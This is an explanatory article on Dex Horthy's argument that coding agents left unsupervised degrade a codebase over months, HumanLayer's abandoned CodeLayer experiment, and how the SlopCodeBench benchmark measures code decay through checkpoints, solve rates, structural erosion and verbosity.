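# Dex Horthy's case that unattended coding agents degrade codebases

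## What did Dex Horthy claim in September 2026?

Dex Horthy is a software engineer and the founder of HumanLayer, a small San Francisco company that made tools for programmers who work with AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code in a loop until it judges a task done. In September 2026, Horthy argued that these agents have become good at single tasks but still wreck a codebase (all the source code behind a product) when people let them change it for months and nobody reads the result. Some companies already work this way, and many people in the industry urge others to do the same.

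Horthy made the claim in *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, an interview by Alex Salkever that the Agentic AI Foundation published on 10 September. The foundation looks after open standards for AI agents. The article also advertises Horthy's talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon North America, held in San Jose on 22 and 23 October. This was one of the foundation's two main conferences of the year, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Announces Global 2026 Events Program* (2026). Salkever works for the organisers of the conference and promotes the same talk in another piece for the foundation, *Code Is Cheap Proof Is the Bottleneck*, signed as editor-in-chief of both the foundation and the Linux Foundation, which hosted the event.

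The programme in wal.sh's *AGNTCon + MCPCon North America 2026* lists Horthy's San Jose talk, "There's No Dark Factory Without Better Software Verifiers", for 11:45 on 22 October. It is easy to confuse with "State of the Software Factory", a ten-minute keynote he was scheduled to give on 18 September at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), the event advertised in a banner above Salkever's article. No recording or written account of either talk seems to have been published by early December 2026, so the interview is the main record of what Horthy claimed in September. Much of the reasoning behind it comes from a talk he gave ten weeks earlier, *Why Software Factories Fail* (2026), which is preserved in full.

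Horthy told Salkever that agents can debug, reverse-engineer, write tests and ship a feature very well if somebody has defined the task. His complaint is about long runs of changes, in which requirements shift and each change builds on the last. Agents imitate the existing code, so one poor decision becomes a pattern that later work copies. The more bad patterns a codebase has, the more likely the next addition is to be bad.

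### How code gets into a product

A harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and working environment. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. When the model outputs a request to open a file or run a command, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back. The distinction matters to Horthy's argument because a company that dislikes its agents' code can rework the harness in an afternoon, for example by adding a second agent to criticise the first, but usually can't retrain the model.

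Programmers on an ordinary team propose changes through pull requests, which have to pass checks and review before the changes join the shared code. Some of the checks are automated tests, short programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the expected result. Then a colleague reads the change. Tests catch code that does the wrong thing, and a good reviewer can also catch code that works but will cause trouble later.

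That second kind of fault concerns maintainability, or how easily programmers can change one part of a program without breaking others. Horthy's example is "shotgun surgery", the programmer Martin Fowler's term for a design in which one small change forces edits in many scattered places. If an online shop calculates sales tax in a single function, a new tax rate requires one edit. But an agent might write the calculation out again each time it needs the tax, once each for the checkout, invoices, refunds and monthly accounts. Every test passes at first because every copy is correct. When the rate changes, someone has to find all four copies, and if they miss the one in refunds, the shop refunds customers the wrong amount.

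A software factory is a pipeline that turns requests, bug reports and incidents into shipped code, largely through agents. Horthy traces the phrase to a 1968 NATO conference, while Osmani's *Software Factories, Light and Dark* credits a paper by Bob Bemer from the same year. In the June talk, Horthy explained the modern version by starting with a typical team of 2022. People decide what they need and record it in a tracker, someone builds it, others review and test it, and it goes to users, whose complaints start the cycle again. Building and review each take hours or days. If an agent does the building, that step takes minutes or hours, and human review becomes the slow step. Companies then add agents to review and test the code. They also route incidents and user feedback directly into the queue, so an engineer wakes up to a proposed fix instead of an alarm.

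The last step is to stop reading the code and put the effort into testing, monitoring and careful release instead. This is unattended development, which Horthy calls "lights-off" and others call the "dark factory". The security company StrongDM described it unusually bluntly in February 2026. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) wrote that humans must neither write nor review the code, and that a team that had not spent at least $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens (the units of text by which AI companies bill) had room to improve.

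### Four claims in one

Horthy tends to deliver his position in one piece. It contains at least four claims, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the next:

1. Coding agents that change a codebase again and again make it worse.
2. Newer models have not put an end to this.
3. A better harness cannot put an end to it.
4. People therefore still have to read the code.

The claim about decay is the easiest to test, at least in outline. A researcher can have an agent extend its own code through many rounds of new requirements and measure the code after each round. Horthy also limited the claim himself. In June he said that HumanLayer's concern was large, complicated codebases, not "vibe coding", the casual building of small programs by prompt. He repeated Addy Osmani's remark that a side project for a dozen users and a ten-year-old enterprise system have almost no constraints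 in common. Horthy added that the codebase need not be old, because agents now produce code so quickly that they begin to struggle after perhaps three to six months. That figure comes from his own experience, and he offered no measurement for it.

Horthy's claim about newer models has a stronger and a weaker version. In June, he granted that models had become far better at one-off problems since 2024 and 2025, but thought that they had "not gotten much better" at improving the quality of a codebase. In Salkever's September summary, the claim is the weaker one that agents "still tend to degrade" the code they work on. A model could improve a great deal and still do that, so a test that runs old and new models through the same sequence of changes might well find the June version false and the September version true.

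Horthy's boldest claim, made to the June audience, was that "no amount of harness engineering" would solve what is fundamentally a training problem, since models learn to pass tests and nothing in that process penalises bad design. He softened this later in the talk, saying that review agents and extra tokens can raise the minimum quality. In August 2026, replying to the software author Robert C. Martin, he was still sceptical that AI review and linting (automatic checking of code against fixed rules) could replace engineers who read the code. The claim about harnesses is hard to test because no number of failed harnesses would rule out that the next one works, though a single harness that kept a codebase healthy for a year would refute it. The title of the San Jose talk also suggests a more conditional claim, that there is no dark factory without better verifiers (automatic checks that score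 a piece of work), which leaves open that better verifiers might make one possible.

Horthy's conclusion that people must read the code is partly advice, and he offered it only for the present. "For now we're stuck reading the code," he said in June, allowing that some future model may remove the need. Even if his other claims are all true, the advice also assumes that human reviewers notice the faults agents leave behind, and that preventing the decay is worth the time spent reading. A company might reasonably accept that decay in a short-lived product. Settling the matter would require comparing teams that review their agents' code with similar teams that don't, over a period long enough for bad design to cause problems.

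### Horthy's stake in the answer

By September 2026, Horthy had worked on software infrastructure for more than a decade. According to *Dex Horthy*, a speaker profile from the conference organiser AI Engineer, he built a route planner for lunar rovers as a summer intern at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in 2008, then maintained internal systems at the social-media company Sprout Social, then spent nearly seven years at Replicated, which helps software vendors run their products on customers' own machines. He also wrote *12-Factor Agents*, a guide to building model-driven software in which ordinary code controls what gets executed. In an August 2025 talk on the guide, he warned that agents work less well as their loops get bigger.

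HumanLayer began with a narrower version of the same worry. Horthy and his collaborators had a prototype agent that could find database tables nobody had queried for 90 days. They did not trust it to delete the tables unsupervised, so they made it ask a person first. Horthy turned that approval step into a product and took it to Y Combinator, the start-up investor, in autumn 2024. Kyle Mistele joined as co-founder in 2025. The product later became a shared workspace where engineers could comment on an agent's research and plans and inspect its changes before a pull request opened. The sales line in Y Combinator's *HumanLayer* is "Ship 2-3x faster without AI slopping up your codebase". The product was free for teams of up to three, while larger teams and enterprises paid, according to AI Engineer's *AI coding tools and agent collaboration*.

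Horthy was selling a remedy for the problem he described. If unattended development works, a workspace for reviewing agents' plans and changes loses much of its purpose. At the end of the June talk, he also announced that HumanLayer would soon offer better verifiers for software quality, which are missing according to the title of his October talk. Salkever concedes in passing that Horthy is "pitching his own book". This doesn't make the claim wrong, but Horthy's impressions of how agents behave, which were most of his evidence until the summer, deserve less weight than a measurement that other people can repeat.

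On 23 October, the day after his slot in San Jose, Horthy and Mistele released the core of HumanLayer as open-source software. On 4 November, Factory announced that it was acquiring HumanLayer, and both founders joined Factory, Horthy as a member of the technical staff. Factory, which Matan Grinberg and Eno Reyes founded in 2023, sells coding agents to large companies. AI Engineer's *AI software engineering agents* describes a plan to bring HumanLayer's shared workstreams, and its way of letting colleagues work together on agents' plans, to Factory's platform. Factory raised $150 million in April at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Gunderson Dettmer's *Factory Announces $150 Million Series C at $1.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes a platform on which "autonomous systems operating in parallel" produce the software. Grinberg, Factory's chief executive, is the guest on a podcast by one of its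 investors, Sequoia Capital's *Factory's Matan Grinberg*, under a headline about a coming "dark factory" where software builds itself. Horthy now works for a company whose public ambitions are somewhat at odds with what he said in September, and he has different incentives when he speaks on the subject from November onwards.

### From no benchmark to one

Horthy gave the June talk, also titled *Harness Engineering is not Enough* (2026), on 30 June at the AI Engineer World's Fair. He believed that models had hardly improved at maintaining a codebase, but said, "I cannot prove this because there are no good benchmarks". He relied on HumanLayer's own bad experience, the shared impression of people who use agents a lot, some headlines about outages, and a report by the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Faros associated heavy use of AI with 54% more bugs per developer and a rise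 of more than 240% in incidents per pull request. These figures compare levels of AI use and don't separate code that people read from code that nobody read, which is the comparison Horthy's advice depends on.

According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, Horthy argued that a better measure of quality would be whether code passes every check as the specification is revealed piece by piece. *SlopCodeBench*, which Gabriel Orlanski and colleagues released in March 2026, already came close to this. It gives an agent a first feature to build and then reveals further requirements in stages, so the agent has to keep extending code it wrote earlier. Horthy did not mention it in June, when he named three other new benchmarks as steps in the right direction.

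Horthy's company, HumanLayer, had published *Benchmarking Opus 5 on Slop Code Bench* online by the end of July. In September, Horthy showed Salkever results from a run on several recent models. The best model fully passed only a third of the stages. The run covered a small part of the benchmark, and Horthy did not call it statistically conclusive. He published a fuller report on 15 October.

This test improves the evidence because anyone with the budget can repeat it and could get a different answer. It is mainly evidence for the claims about decay and about newer models. Because the agents work alone, it can't show that a human reviewer would have kept the code in order. For that claim, Horthy still relied in September on the experience of his own company, which had let agents run with little supervision for three or four months and ended up archiving the entire codebase.

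## What happened when HumanLayer stopped reading its code?

In the summer of 2025, HumanLayer was using coding agents to build its product, CodeLayer, an open-source desktop program that let a programmer run several Claude Code sessions in parallel. That July or August, the team stopped reading the code the agents wrote. People still wrote specifications and read the agents' plans, but they left the coding to the agents. By the end of the year, HumanLayer had thrown away almost all of the code and started again.

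Nearly everything publicly known about this comes from Horthy. He told the story on two 2026 podcasts (Qodo's *Closing the gap*, in May, and Heavybit's *The Limits of Lights-Out Coding with Dexter Horthy*), in his World's Fair talk in June, and in Salkever's September interview for the Agentic AI Foundation. The experiment had ended about five months before the May podcast.

### What Horthy expected

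Horthy was enthusiastic at first. He told Qodo that the idea was to write very good specs, "let the model cook" and hope that it was smart enough. One encouraging example was a programming language that an agent had produced that June using "Ralph Wiggum", programmers' name for running an agent in a simple loop.

Horthy's public statements from those weeks were confident. On 5 August, BoundaryML's *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025) advertised his tips for pushing coding tools to their limits while shipping "well-tested, bug-free code". On 29 August, he published *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2025), which argued that then-current models could already do a lot in large, established codebases. Conffab's *Getting AI to Work in Complex Codebases* reprints a passage in which he reported that Claude Code could handle 300,000 lines of Rust, do a week's work in a day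 and produce code that passed expert review.

The Rust code was probably that of BAML, a project of Horthy's podcast co-host Vaibhav Gupta, since AI Engineer describes the two of them trying the method there. So experts were reading the code in the case he boasted about, while HumanLayer had stopped reading its own. HumanLayer's abandoned codebase was also much smaller, at 30,000 to 40,000 lines, so size alone can't explain why it went wrong. The comparison is loose because HumanLayer's agents built on their own work for months, while the agents at BAML made separate changes to a project that people had designed.

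Horthy hasn't said exactly which models wrote CodeLayer. In a December 2025 interview with Chroma, *Dex Horthy on Agents and Context Engineering*, he described the setup that HumanLayer had long used with Claude Code. Anthropic's Opus 4.1 directed the work and handed searches to Sonnet, a faster and weaker model. He didn't trust Sonnet with long instructions because, given six steps, it would get halfway through the third and drop the rest. Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025, so if the experiment began in July, it must have begun with an older model.

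### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Start | Length | Human supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qodo, May 2026 | August 2025 | "five-ish months" | People wrote specs and did not read code | Team replaced almost all of the product in November and December |
| Horthy's talk, June 2026 | July 2025 | Not given | "Full lights off" | Team went back to reading code |
| Heavybit, 2026 | Not given | Not given | People read plans and did not read code | Team discarded the open-source product and rebuilt it in November and December |
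| Agentic AI Foundation, September 2026 | Not given | Three or four months | "Lightly supervised"; team left questionable code in on purpose | Company archived the whole codebase |

The dates are close enough for events recalled a year later, but the disagreement about supervision matters more. If the team left questionable code in on purpose, somebody must have read at least some of the code. Leaving it in also changes what the experiment tested. In May, Horthy described a team that trusted its agents and found out it was wrong. In September, he described a team that saw bad code and held back to find out whether the agents would recover. That is a harsher test, since a company that really wanted unattended development to work could have told its agents to clean up as they went.

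Horthy doubts that cleaning up would have helped much. He told Heavybit that models can carry out huge refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does) but won't start one unprompted. When he asks for one without saying what to fix, he said, he almost always throws the result away. He hasn't said whether HumanLayer tried this in 2025. He has also said little about the tests, monitoring or reviewing agents that replaced human readers, although unattended development depends on them.

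### How one fault becomes an emergency

By the end, CodeLayer contained what Horthy called an "insanely complicated state machine". A state machine is code that tracks which stage something has reached and which stages can follow. An agent session, for example, could be running, waiting for permission or finished. CodeLayer's state machine involved four processes, or running programs, each with its own memory, so they had to send one another messages to stay in sync. According to Salkever, they did this through sockets, standard input and output, and a "peculiar event bus", a channel that broadcasts messages to any part of the system that is listening.

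Suppose one process marks a session as finished while that session's permission request is still on its way to another process. The user then sees a request from a session that no longer exists. Each program may look correct on its own, because the fault is in the order the messages arrive in.

Some of this division is ordinary, since many desktop programs run the window separately from the service that does the work. In its release notes for 4 August, HumanLayer (2025) told people who had installed CodeLayer by hand to stop a separate background process. The number of processes is therefore weak evidence of bad design by itself. Horthy complained about how complicated the whole system had become.

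In the June talk, Horthy described what happens when such a system breaks. The engineer gives the fault to an agent, which fails to fix it. The engineer writes a better prompt, then has the agent research how the relevant code works, then tries to reproduce the fault on demand to test each fix. If the agent still can't solve it, a person has to go into code that nobody has read for three months, while the site is still down and users are angry.

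The delay arises because the engineer no longer knows the code. Reviewing pull requests catches mistakes and keeps the reviewer's knowledge of the code up to date. An engineer who had read CodeLayer's changes as they came in would know which process kept the record of each session and could start looking there. After three months away from the code, the engineer has to work out the design before looking for the fault. There may be no colleague to ask, because no person made the detailed choices. The specs and plans are of limited help because they describe what the team wanted, and the fault lies where the code does something else.

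If an engineer can carefully read 500 lines an hour, a rate chosen only for illustration, 35,000 lines take 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. Reading every change as it arrived would probably have taken longer in total, because agents also write code that later changes replace. So a team that skips review can save time overall and still be badly off, because it has to read the code during an outage.

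It is unclear how much of this happened at HumanLayer. In June, Horthy told the story mostly in the second person ("your site was down"). On Heavybit, he posed it as a question about what might happen after three months of not reading the code. He didn't say in either account what the fault was, how long the outage lasted or whether anyone found the cause. CodeLayer ran on users' own computers, so a bug in it wouldn't normally take down a website. But the company also had an older approval service, which Horthy told Chroma it was winding down.

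The fault may have been a race condition, a bug that depends on which of two events happens first. Four processes passing messages are prone to these. Duckbill's *Coding Agents, Chaos, and the Future of Dev Work with Dexter Horthy*, another podcast, has a chapter on a race condition at HumanLayer, followed by one on rewrites, though that chapter may be about a different bug.

### Why the company rebuilt

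Horthy blames the code's poor condition, rather than a single outage, for HumanLayer's decision to give up on it. He told Qodo that the code was terrible and very hard to work in, and told Heavybit that rebuilding from scratch had become easier than fixing everything wrong with it. His co-founder spent about two weeks typing code by hand in an ordinary editor to get the basic structure right. The company also went back to reading its code, and later put more of its effort into agreeing on designs before agents write anything.

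This fits the little evidence that survives from the time. HumanLayer was still publishing nightly builds of CodeLayer on 30 October 2025, just before the months in which Horthy places the rebuild. Salkever's statement that the company "archived" the codebase may not refer to archiving on GitHub, which makes a repository read-only. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes public code, listed HumanLayer's main repository as not archived in February 2026, with changes as recent as that month. The company may have archived it later, or Salkever may have meant only that it set the old code aside.

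The product was changing at the same time. In the Chroma interview, Horthy described work on an unreleased feature that would let several people edit documents and write prompts together. A company moving from a desktop tool for individual programmers towards a shared workspace might rewrite even a sound codebase. Horthy doesn't give this as a reason, and two weeks of typing by hand suggests despair about the old code. But the change of product makes the decision to rewrite weaker evidence of how bad that code was.

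### Where "three to six months" comes from

Horthy estimates that agents begin to struggle in a codebase after perhaps three to six months, based mainly on this experiment. When he gave the figure in June, he cited HumanLayer's experience in July 2025 as his reason. He repeated the estimate in Mastra's *The Software Factory* (2026), a podcast released a week later.

He also told Qodo that many other programmers stopped reading code in December 2025 and January 2026, and that by April he was seeing a "huge outpouring" of people on Twitter who were going back to reading it. He inferred a cycle of about five months from this and his own experience. Such posts are poor evidence of timing, because people who were happy with their unread code had less reason to post, and programmers who follow one another may change their minds together, whatever the state of their codebases.

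Months are also an awkward unit for measuring how code degrades, because code that nobody changes doesn't get messier. In Dev Interrupted's *Why software factories fail without humans* (2026), Horthy contrasted software with cars and golf clubs. A finished car has no effect on the next one, but a bad change to a program makes later changes harder until somebody fixes it. On that reasoning, the number of changes should matter more than the time elapsed.

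In a forecast closer to this, Horthy told Heavybit that five features a day for six weeks would leave "a ball of spaghetti", even with models as recent as GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Fable. That is about 200 features, or two years' worth for a team that adds two a week. He hasn't said how many changes HumanLayer made in 2025, so it is impossible to tell whether his two estimates agree.

The estimate also doesn't separate when a codebase becomes hard to work in from when its owners notice. A team that doesn't read its code will probably notice late. HumanLayer's agents may have been struggling for weeks before the team gave up, so the four or five months could overstate how long the code stayed workable.

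### How far to trust the story

The basic story is credible because Horthy had good reason to want the experiment to succeed. In August 2025 he was telling other programmers to stop reading their code, and reversing himself meant giving up most of his own product. The details deserve more caution because, by the time he told the story in 2026, a dramatic failure helped his sales pitch.

HumanLayer specialised in coding agents and wrote its specs carefully, yet it still ended up with a fairly small codebase that it preferred to abandon. This shows that it can happen to people who know what they are doing, but one case can't show how often it happens. It also can't show that skipping review was the cause, because no second team built CodeLayer with ordinary review, and start-ups also throw away early products when they have read every line of the code.

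Another difficulty is the age of the models, since Opus 4.1 was more than a year old when Horthy spoke to Salkever. Horthy conceded to Heavybit that the scope and complexity of what people can build "without caring about the code" grows with every new model. If he is right, a team using a late-2026 model could work longer before it had to return to the code. CodeLayer's failure can't show how much longer, or whether the team would have to return at all.

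Ecosyste.ms counted 800 forks, or copies, of HumanLayer's public repository by February 2026. The version history from July to November 2025 may survive in some of them. If it does, a researcher could measure how duplication and complexity grew from week to week while agents worked unattended. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement.

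## How does SlopCodeBench measure the decay of code?

SlopCodeBench gives an agent a series of new requirements and has it extend its own code to meet them. After each stage, called a checkpoint, the benchmark's software tests the program and measures the code. This isolates what the agent does to the code, whereas even a full version history of CodeLayer would mix the agents' work with everything else going on at a young company.

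Gabriel Orlanski, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, leads the project, with co-authors there, at Washington State University and at MIT. In a January 2026 interview about *SlopCodeBench*, he said that coding tools kept leaving his code in a state that was hard to recover from, while existing benchmarks stopped evaluating a solution as soon as it passed. In SWE-bench, the best known of them, an agent receives a snapshot of a real project and has to resolve one issue. A fix that passes the tests completes the task, even if it makes the code harder to change later.

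The benchmark began with 18 problems and had 20 in the March 2026 paper. Snorkel AI, one of the project's funders, lists 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints in version 1.0 on its *SlopCode Bench* page. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints. One problem is to write a program that schedules backups, and another is to write a manufacturing planner for the video game *EVE Online*.

The other funders are DARPA (the US military's research agency) and the National Science Foundation. Snorkel sells a platform for developing AI data and works with leading AI labs. Its chief scientist, Frederic Sala, co-authored the benchmark. The company has some interest in showing where models fall short, but anyone can download the problems and tests and repeat the scoring.

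### Why the agent must keep its own code

At the first checkpoint, the agent starts in an empty folder and has up to two hours to write a program that meets the specification. The benchmark then copies the folder into a fresh container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and starts a new session with the next specification. Nothing else survives. The agent loses its earlier conversation, its command history and any packages it had installed. The *SlopCodeBench* paper writes the process as

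yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

where π is the agent, xᵢ is the specification at checkpoint i, and yᵢ is the folder the agent leaves behind. The starting folder, y₀, is empty.

Wiping the conversation matters because an agent that remembered why it had written something could navigate confusing code. Without that memory, it has to work out the design from the code, much like HumanLayer's engineers when they returned to code they hadn't read for months. The agent can still leave notes or clear documentation in the folder for the next one.

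Keeping the agent's own code matters even more. If the researchers replaced it with a good human-written version before each new checkpoint, an agent that made a mess in the first round would start the second with clean code, and the mess wouldn't make its later work any harder. CodeFlowBench, an earlier benchmark, supplies reference solutions for previous rounds in this way. Benchmarks that draw their tasks from the history of open-source projects have a similar limitation, because people made the early decisions. They are a fairer test of an agent joining an established project, but they can't show what happens when agents build on agents' work, which is the situation Horthy warns about.

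The specifications describe only what a user or another program can see from outside, such as which command to type and what the program should print. They never include function names or instructions for dividing the code into files. Requiring a function called `load_language`, for example, would make a design decision for the agent. The tests also run the program from outside and ignore trivial differences in formatting, so two programs with completely different designs can get full marks. In principle the programs could be in any language, and the problems are available for five, but the team ran its experiments only in Python to save money.

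The agent never sees the tests. It gets the specification and a few examples, and has to work out the edge cases itself. Visible tests could reveal hints about the design, and an agent that could run them might keep patching its code until they passed. The drawback of hiding them is that an agent may fail a test because it missed something in the specification, not because its code has decayed. Orlanski has also published the complete test scripts in *SCBench Problems*, under the username gabeorlanski, so future models may be trained on them.

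Under the standard instructions, the agent must write a program that "100% solves the specification", followed by the line "That is all you need to do." The instructions don't mention maintainability, and at the first checkpoint the agent doesn't know that more requirements are coming. A human contractor with the same brief might reasonably write a quick script. The main results therefore describe what agents do by default, though the team also tried asking for tidier code.

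### Five rounds of code_search

The problem that the paper uses as its running example, code_search, asks for a command-line tool that searches a folder of source code. The user supplies a file of rules, and the tool prints the location and text of every match. The catalogue rates it as easy. Its five checkpoints are:

1. Find exact text, or text that fits a regular expression (a pattern such as "any number followed by a comma"), in Python files.
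2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too, and let each rule apply to only some of the languages.
3. Match the structure of code as well as its text.
4. Pick out particular kinds of code element, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

The third checkpoint is a much bigger step than the second. In a structural rule, `$X` stands for any single piece of code and must match the same text each time it appears in the rule. The rule `$X == $X` would find every place where a programmer has compared something with itself, which is usually a mistake. To apply such rules properly, the tool needs a parser, which breaks code into a tree of its parts, and a grammar for each language.

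The quickest way to pass all the tests at the first checkpoint is to have the main routine loop over every file whose name ends in `.py`. To add other languages cleanly at the second checkpoint, the agent has to move the file-finding code into its own function and reorganise the main routine. It can also pass by adding an `if` for JavaScript and another for C++ wherever the language makes a difference, but by the fifth checkpoint those checks may be scattered through the code that finds files, applies rules, parses and makes fixes. Adding three languages then means editing all of that code, which is the "shotgun surgery" of the sales-tax example. An agent that had kept one table of languages, with the file extensions and parser for each, could do most of the job by adding three rows.

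An attentive agent might see this coming, because the first specification already lets each rule list its languages, although the only value it allows is "python". But many programmers refuse on principle to build for requirements nobody has asked for yet, and they have a point. Hard-coding Python in the first version does no lasting harm if the agent reorganises the code for the second, and the benchmark allows it to reorganise at any time.

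Code can also decay after a good initial design. A post on the SlopCodeBench blog describes how GPT-5.3 Codex began code_search sensibly, with one shared code path for exact and regular-expression matches. When the third checkpoint added structural rules, the model disabled the shared path for them and wrote a separate one.

Orlanski and his colleagues wrote the problems by hand. He had considered taking them from GitHub, but too many unrelated things change between features in a real project. The team also chose the sequences so that early design decisions would matter later. This makes differences between agents easier to see, but it probably also makes the requirements harsher than in an ordinary project, where many new features have little to do with the old ones. The benchmark is milder in length, since its longest problems have eight rounds, while Horthy's forecast of "a ball of spaghetti"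 was for about 200 features.

### When a checkpoint counts as solved

Each checkpoint has up to four groups of tests:

- Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.
- Functionality tests check the rest of the required behaviour in detail.
- Error tests check what the program does when something goes wrong, such as when a user supplies bad input.
- Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so the first checkpoint has none. A regression is the breaking of something that worked before a change.

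The benchmark combines these groups into three solve rates. Each is the percentage of checkpoints at which the program passes every test in the groups marked "yes".

| Solve rate | Core | Functionality | Error | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Core | Yes | No | No | No |

Under strict scoring, one early mistake can cause a failure at every later checkpoint. The first code_search specification requires the tool to skip any file it can't decode. Suppose an agent's tool crashes on such files and fails one functionality test, but the agent's work is otherwise perfect across all five checkpoints. That test returns as a regression test at every later checkpoint, and the tool fails it each time. The strict solve rate is then 0 out of 5, while the isolated rate is 4 out of 5 and the core rate is 5 out of 5.

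The agent could still fix the crash and pass the regression tests at later checkpoints, because those tests run on the current code. But nobody tells it that a test has failed. Orlanski said in the interview that when a model misses something like this, the case is "never ever discovered again".

Something similar happened in a problem called execution_server, which asks for a small web server that runs commands on request. At the third checkpoint, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 wrote a check that wrongly rejected JSON files containing only a simple value, such as a single number. Its program passed 93 of 103 tests, while GPT-5.3 Codex's passed 100. Two checkpoints later, after both agents had added chains of commands and a cache, Opus's program passed 177 of 187 tests and Codex's passed 184, still a gap of seven. Neither program passed every test at either checkpoint, so strict scoring counts both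 as failures and doesn't show that Codex's came closer.

Regression tests also catch new code that breaks old behaviour. When the third checkpoint of the backup problem added a requirement, GPT-5.3 Codex made a destination mandatory for every backup job. Older schedules lacked that field, so its program rejected them and failed 28 tests from the first two checkpoints. Opus 4.6 kept the old schedules working but left out the new check.

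A drop in the strict solve rate from one checkpoint to the next is weak evidence of decay, because the number of tests grows. The blog post lists 45 tests for execution_server at the first checkpoint and 187 at the fifth. If a program had an independent 99% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing all of them would drop from 64% to 15% even if the code got no worse. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true effect is probably smaller, but the growing number of tests is still a good reason to measure the code as well as its behaviour.

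### Structural erosion

The paper's first measure of the code, structural erosion, increases as more of a program's decisions end up in a few huge functions. It is based on cyclomatic complexity (CC), which the computer scientist Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976 as a count of the independent routes through a piece of code. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a CC of 1, and each decision point, such as an `if` or a loop, adds 1. Someone who changes a function with a CC of 12 has 11 decision points to keep in mind.

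Each function f then gets a "mass" that also takes account of its length:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of source lines of code. Because of the square root, a function four times as long has only twice the mass, so complexity counts for more than length. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that sits in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

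The cutoff of 10 comes from Radon, a popular tool for analysing Python code. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only C is over the cutoff, so erosion is 120/166, or 0.72. Now suppose the agent splits C into two functions of 49 lines each, one with a CC of 6 and the other with a CC of 7. The program still has the same number of decision points (the two CCs add up to 13 rather than 12 because every function's CC starts at 1). But no function is over the cutoff any more, so erosion falls to 0.

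The split is a real improvement if C had two distinct jobs, but the score is just as good if the agent cut C in half at an arbitrary point, which may make the code harder to follow. An agent can also lower the score without changing C. Ten new functions, each with a CC of 2 and nine lines, would add 60 to the total mass and bring erosion down to 120/226, or 0.53, though C would be no easier to change. The measure works best when nobody is trying to improve the score, which is roughly the case under the standard prompt.

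The paper gives the example of `find_matches_in_file()` in code_search, which had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint. The function determines the kind of rule, prepares the search accordingly, and later checks the kind again to decide how to handle the results. Most of the program's decisions had ended up in this function. Orlanski counts this as technical debt, meaning work that somebody will have to do later because of a shortcut now. He said he would bet a lot of money that a function with 30 `if` statements eventually breaks.

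The erosion score would probably not have reflected much of what went wrong with CodeLayer. The trouble lay in how its four processes fitted together, and each process could have consisted of short, simple functions and scored near 0.

### Verbosity

The other measure, verbosity, is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that are flagged, cloned or both) ÷ (all lines of code)

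SlopCodeBench flags wasteful code using rules written for AST-Grep, a tool that searches code by its structure. Each rule describes a pattern that a programmer could write more briefly. One matches `a < b and b < c`, which can be shortened in Python to `a < b < c`. Another matches code that works out the larger of two numbers by hand instead of calling Python's built-in `max` function. Cloned lines are those that repeat the structure of other lines in the program.

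A line that is both flagged and cloned counts once. If a 200-line program has 40 flagged lines and 30 cloned lines, and 10 of these are both, then 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 lines count, and verbosity is 60/200, or 0.30.

A duplicated line adds as much to the score as a line flagged for a long-winded comparison, though duplication is more serious. Duplication caused the bug in the sales-tax example, whereas a long-winded comparison is mostly a matter of taste, and a reader would hardly notice it. Snorkel's page reports the flagged and cloned percentages separately, which is more informative than the combined figure.

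Both measures have changed since SlopCodeBench launched. According to a post introducing the benchmark, the verbosity score originally included a language model's judgments of the code against 45 criteria, and the erosion score included warnings from an automatic style checker. The current formulas don't use a language model as a judge, so anyone who applies the same rules to the same code should get the same result.

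The rules have changed too. The paper mentions 137, while Snorkel AI lists 205 distinct rules. Snorkel's table gives Opus 4.5 a verbosity of 0.30, but the revised paper gives 0.43 for what appears to be the same run, with the same harness version and cost per checkpoint. Verbosity scores are therefore safe to compare only within a single table.

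## What did the benchmark's authors find?

No agent in either version of the SlopCodeBench paper completed a whole problem without failing a test. In the revised version, Orlanski and his colleagues ran 15 models on all 36 problems. The best, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. Most of the programs scored worse on structural erosion and verbosity as the agents extended them.

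The March 2026 version covered 11 models and 20 problems, and its best strict solve rate was higher, at 17.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The best rate has since dropped because the problems are harder. Opus 4.6 scores 9.7% on the larger set, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard. The 16 added problems average 6.4 checkpoints, compared with 4.7 for the original 20, so an agent has more rounds to go wrong in and more old behaviour to preserve. In October 2026 the leaderboard still had GPT 5.5 in first place, with a strict solve rate of 14.3%, one checkpoint fewer than in the paper. It listed no newer model.

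### Why 15% and 67% can describe the same work

GPT 5.5's isolated solve rate was 28.1%, and its core solve rate was 66.8%. A reader who sees only the strict rate will think the model fails nearly all the time, and one who sees only the core rate will think it usually succeeds. The three percentages correspond to 29, 55 and 131 of the 196 checkpoints. Any checkpoint that passes the strict standard also passes the other two, so simple subtraction shows where the rest went wrong:

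| Result at the checkpoint | Checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Failed a core test | 65 |
| Passed the core tests but failed another new test | 76 |
| Passed all the new tests but failed an old one | 26 |
| Passed everything | 29 |

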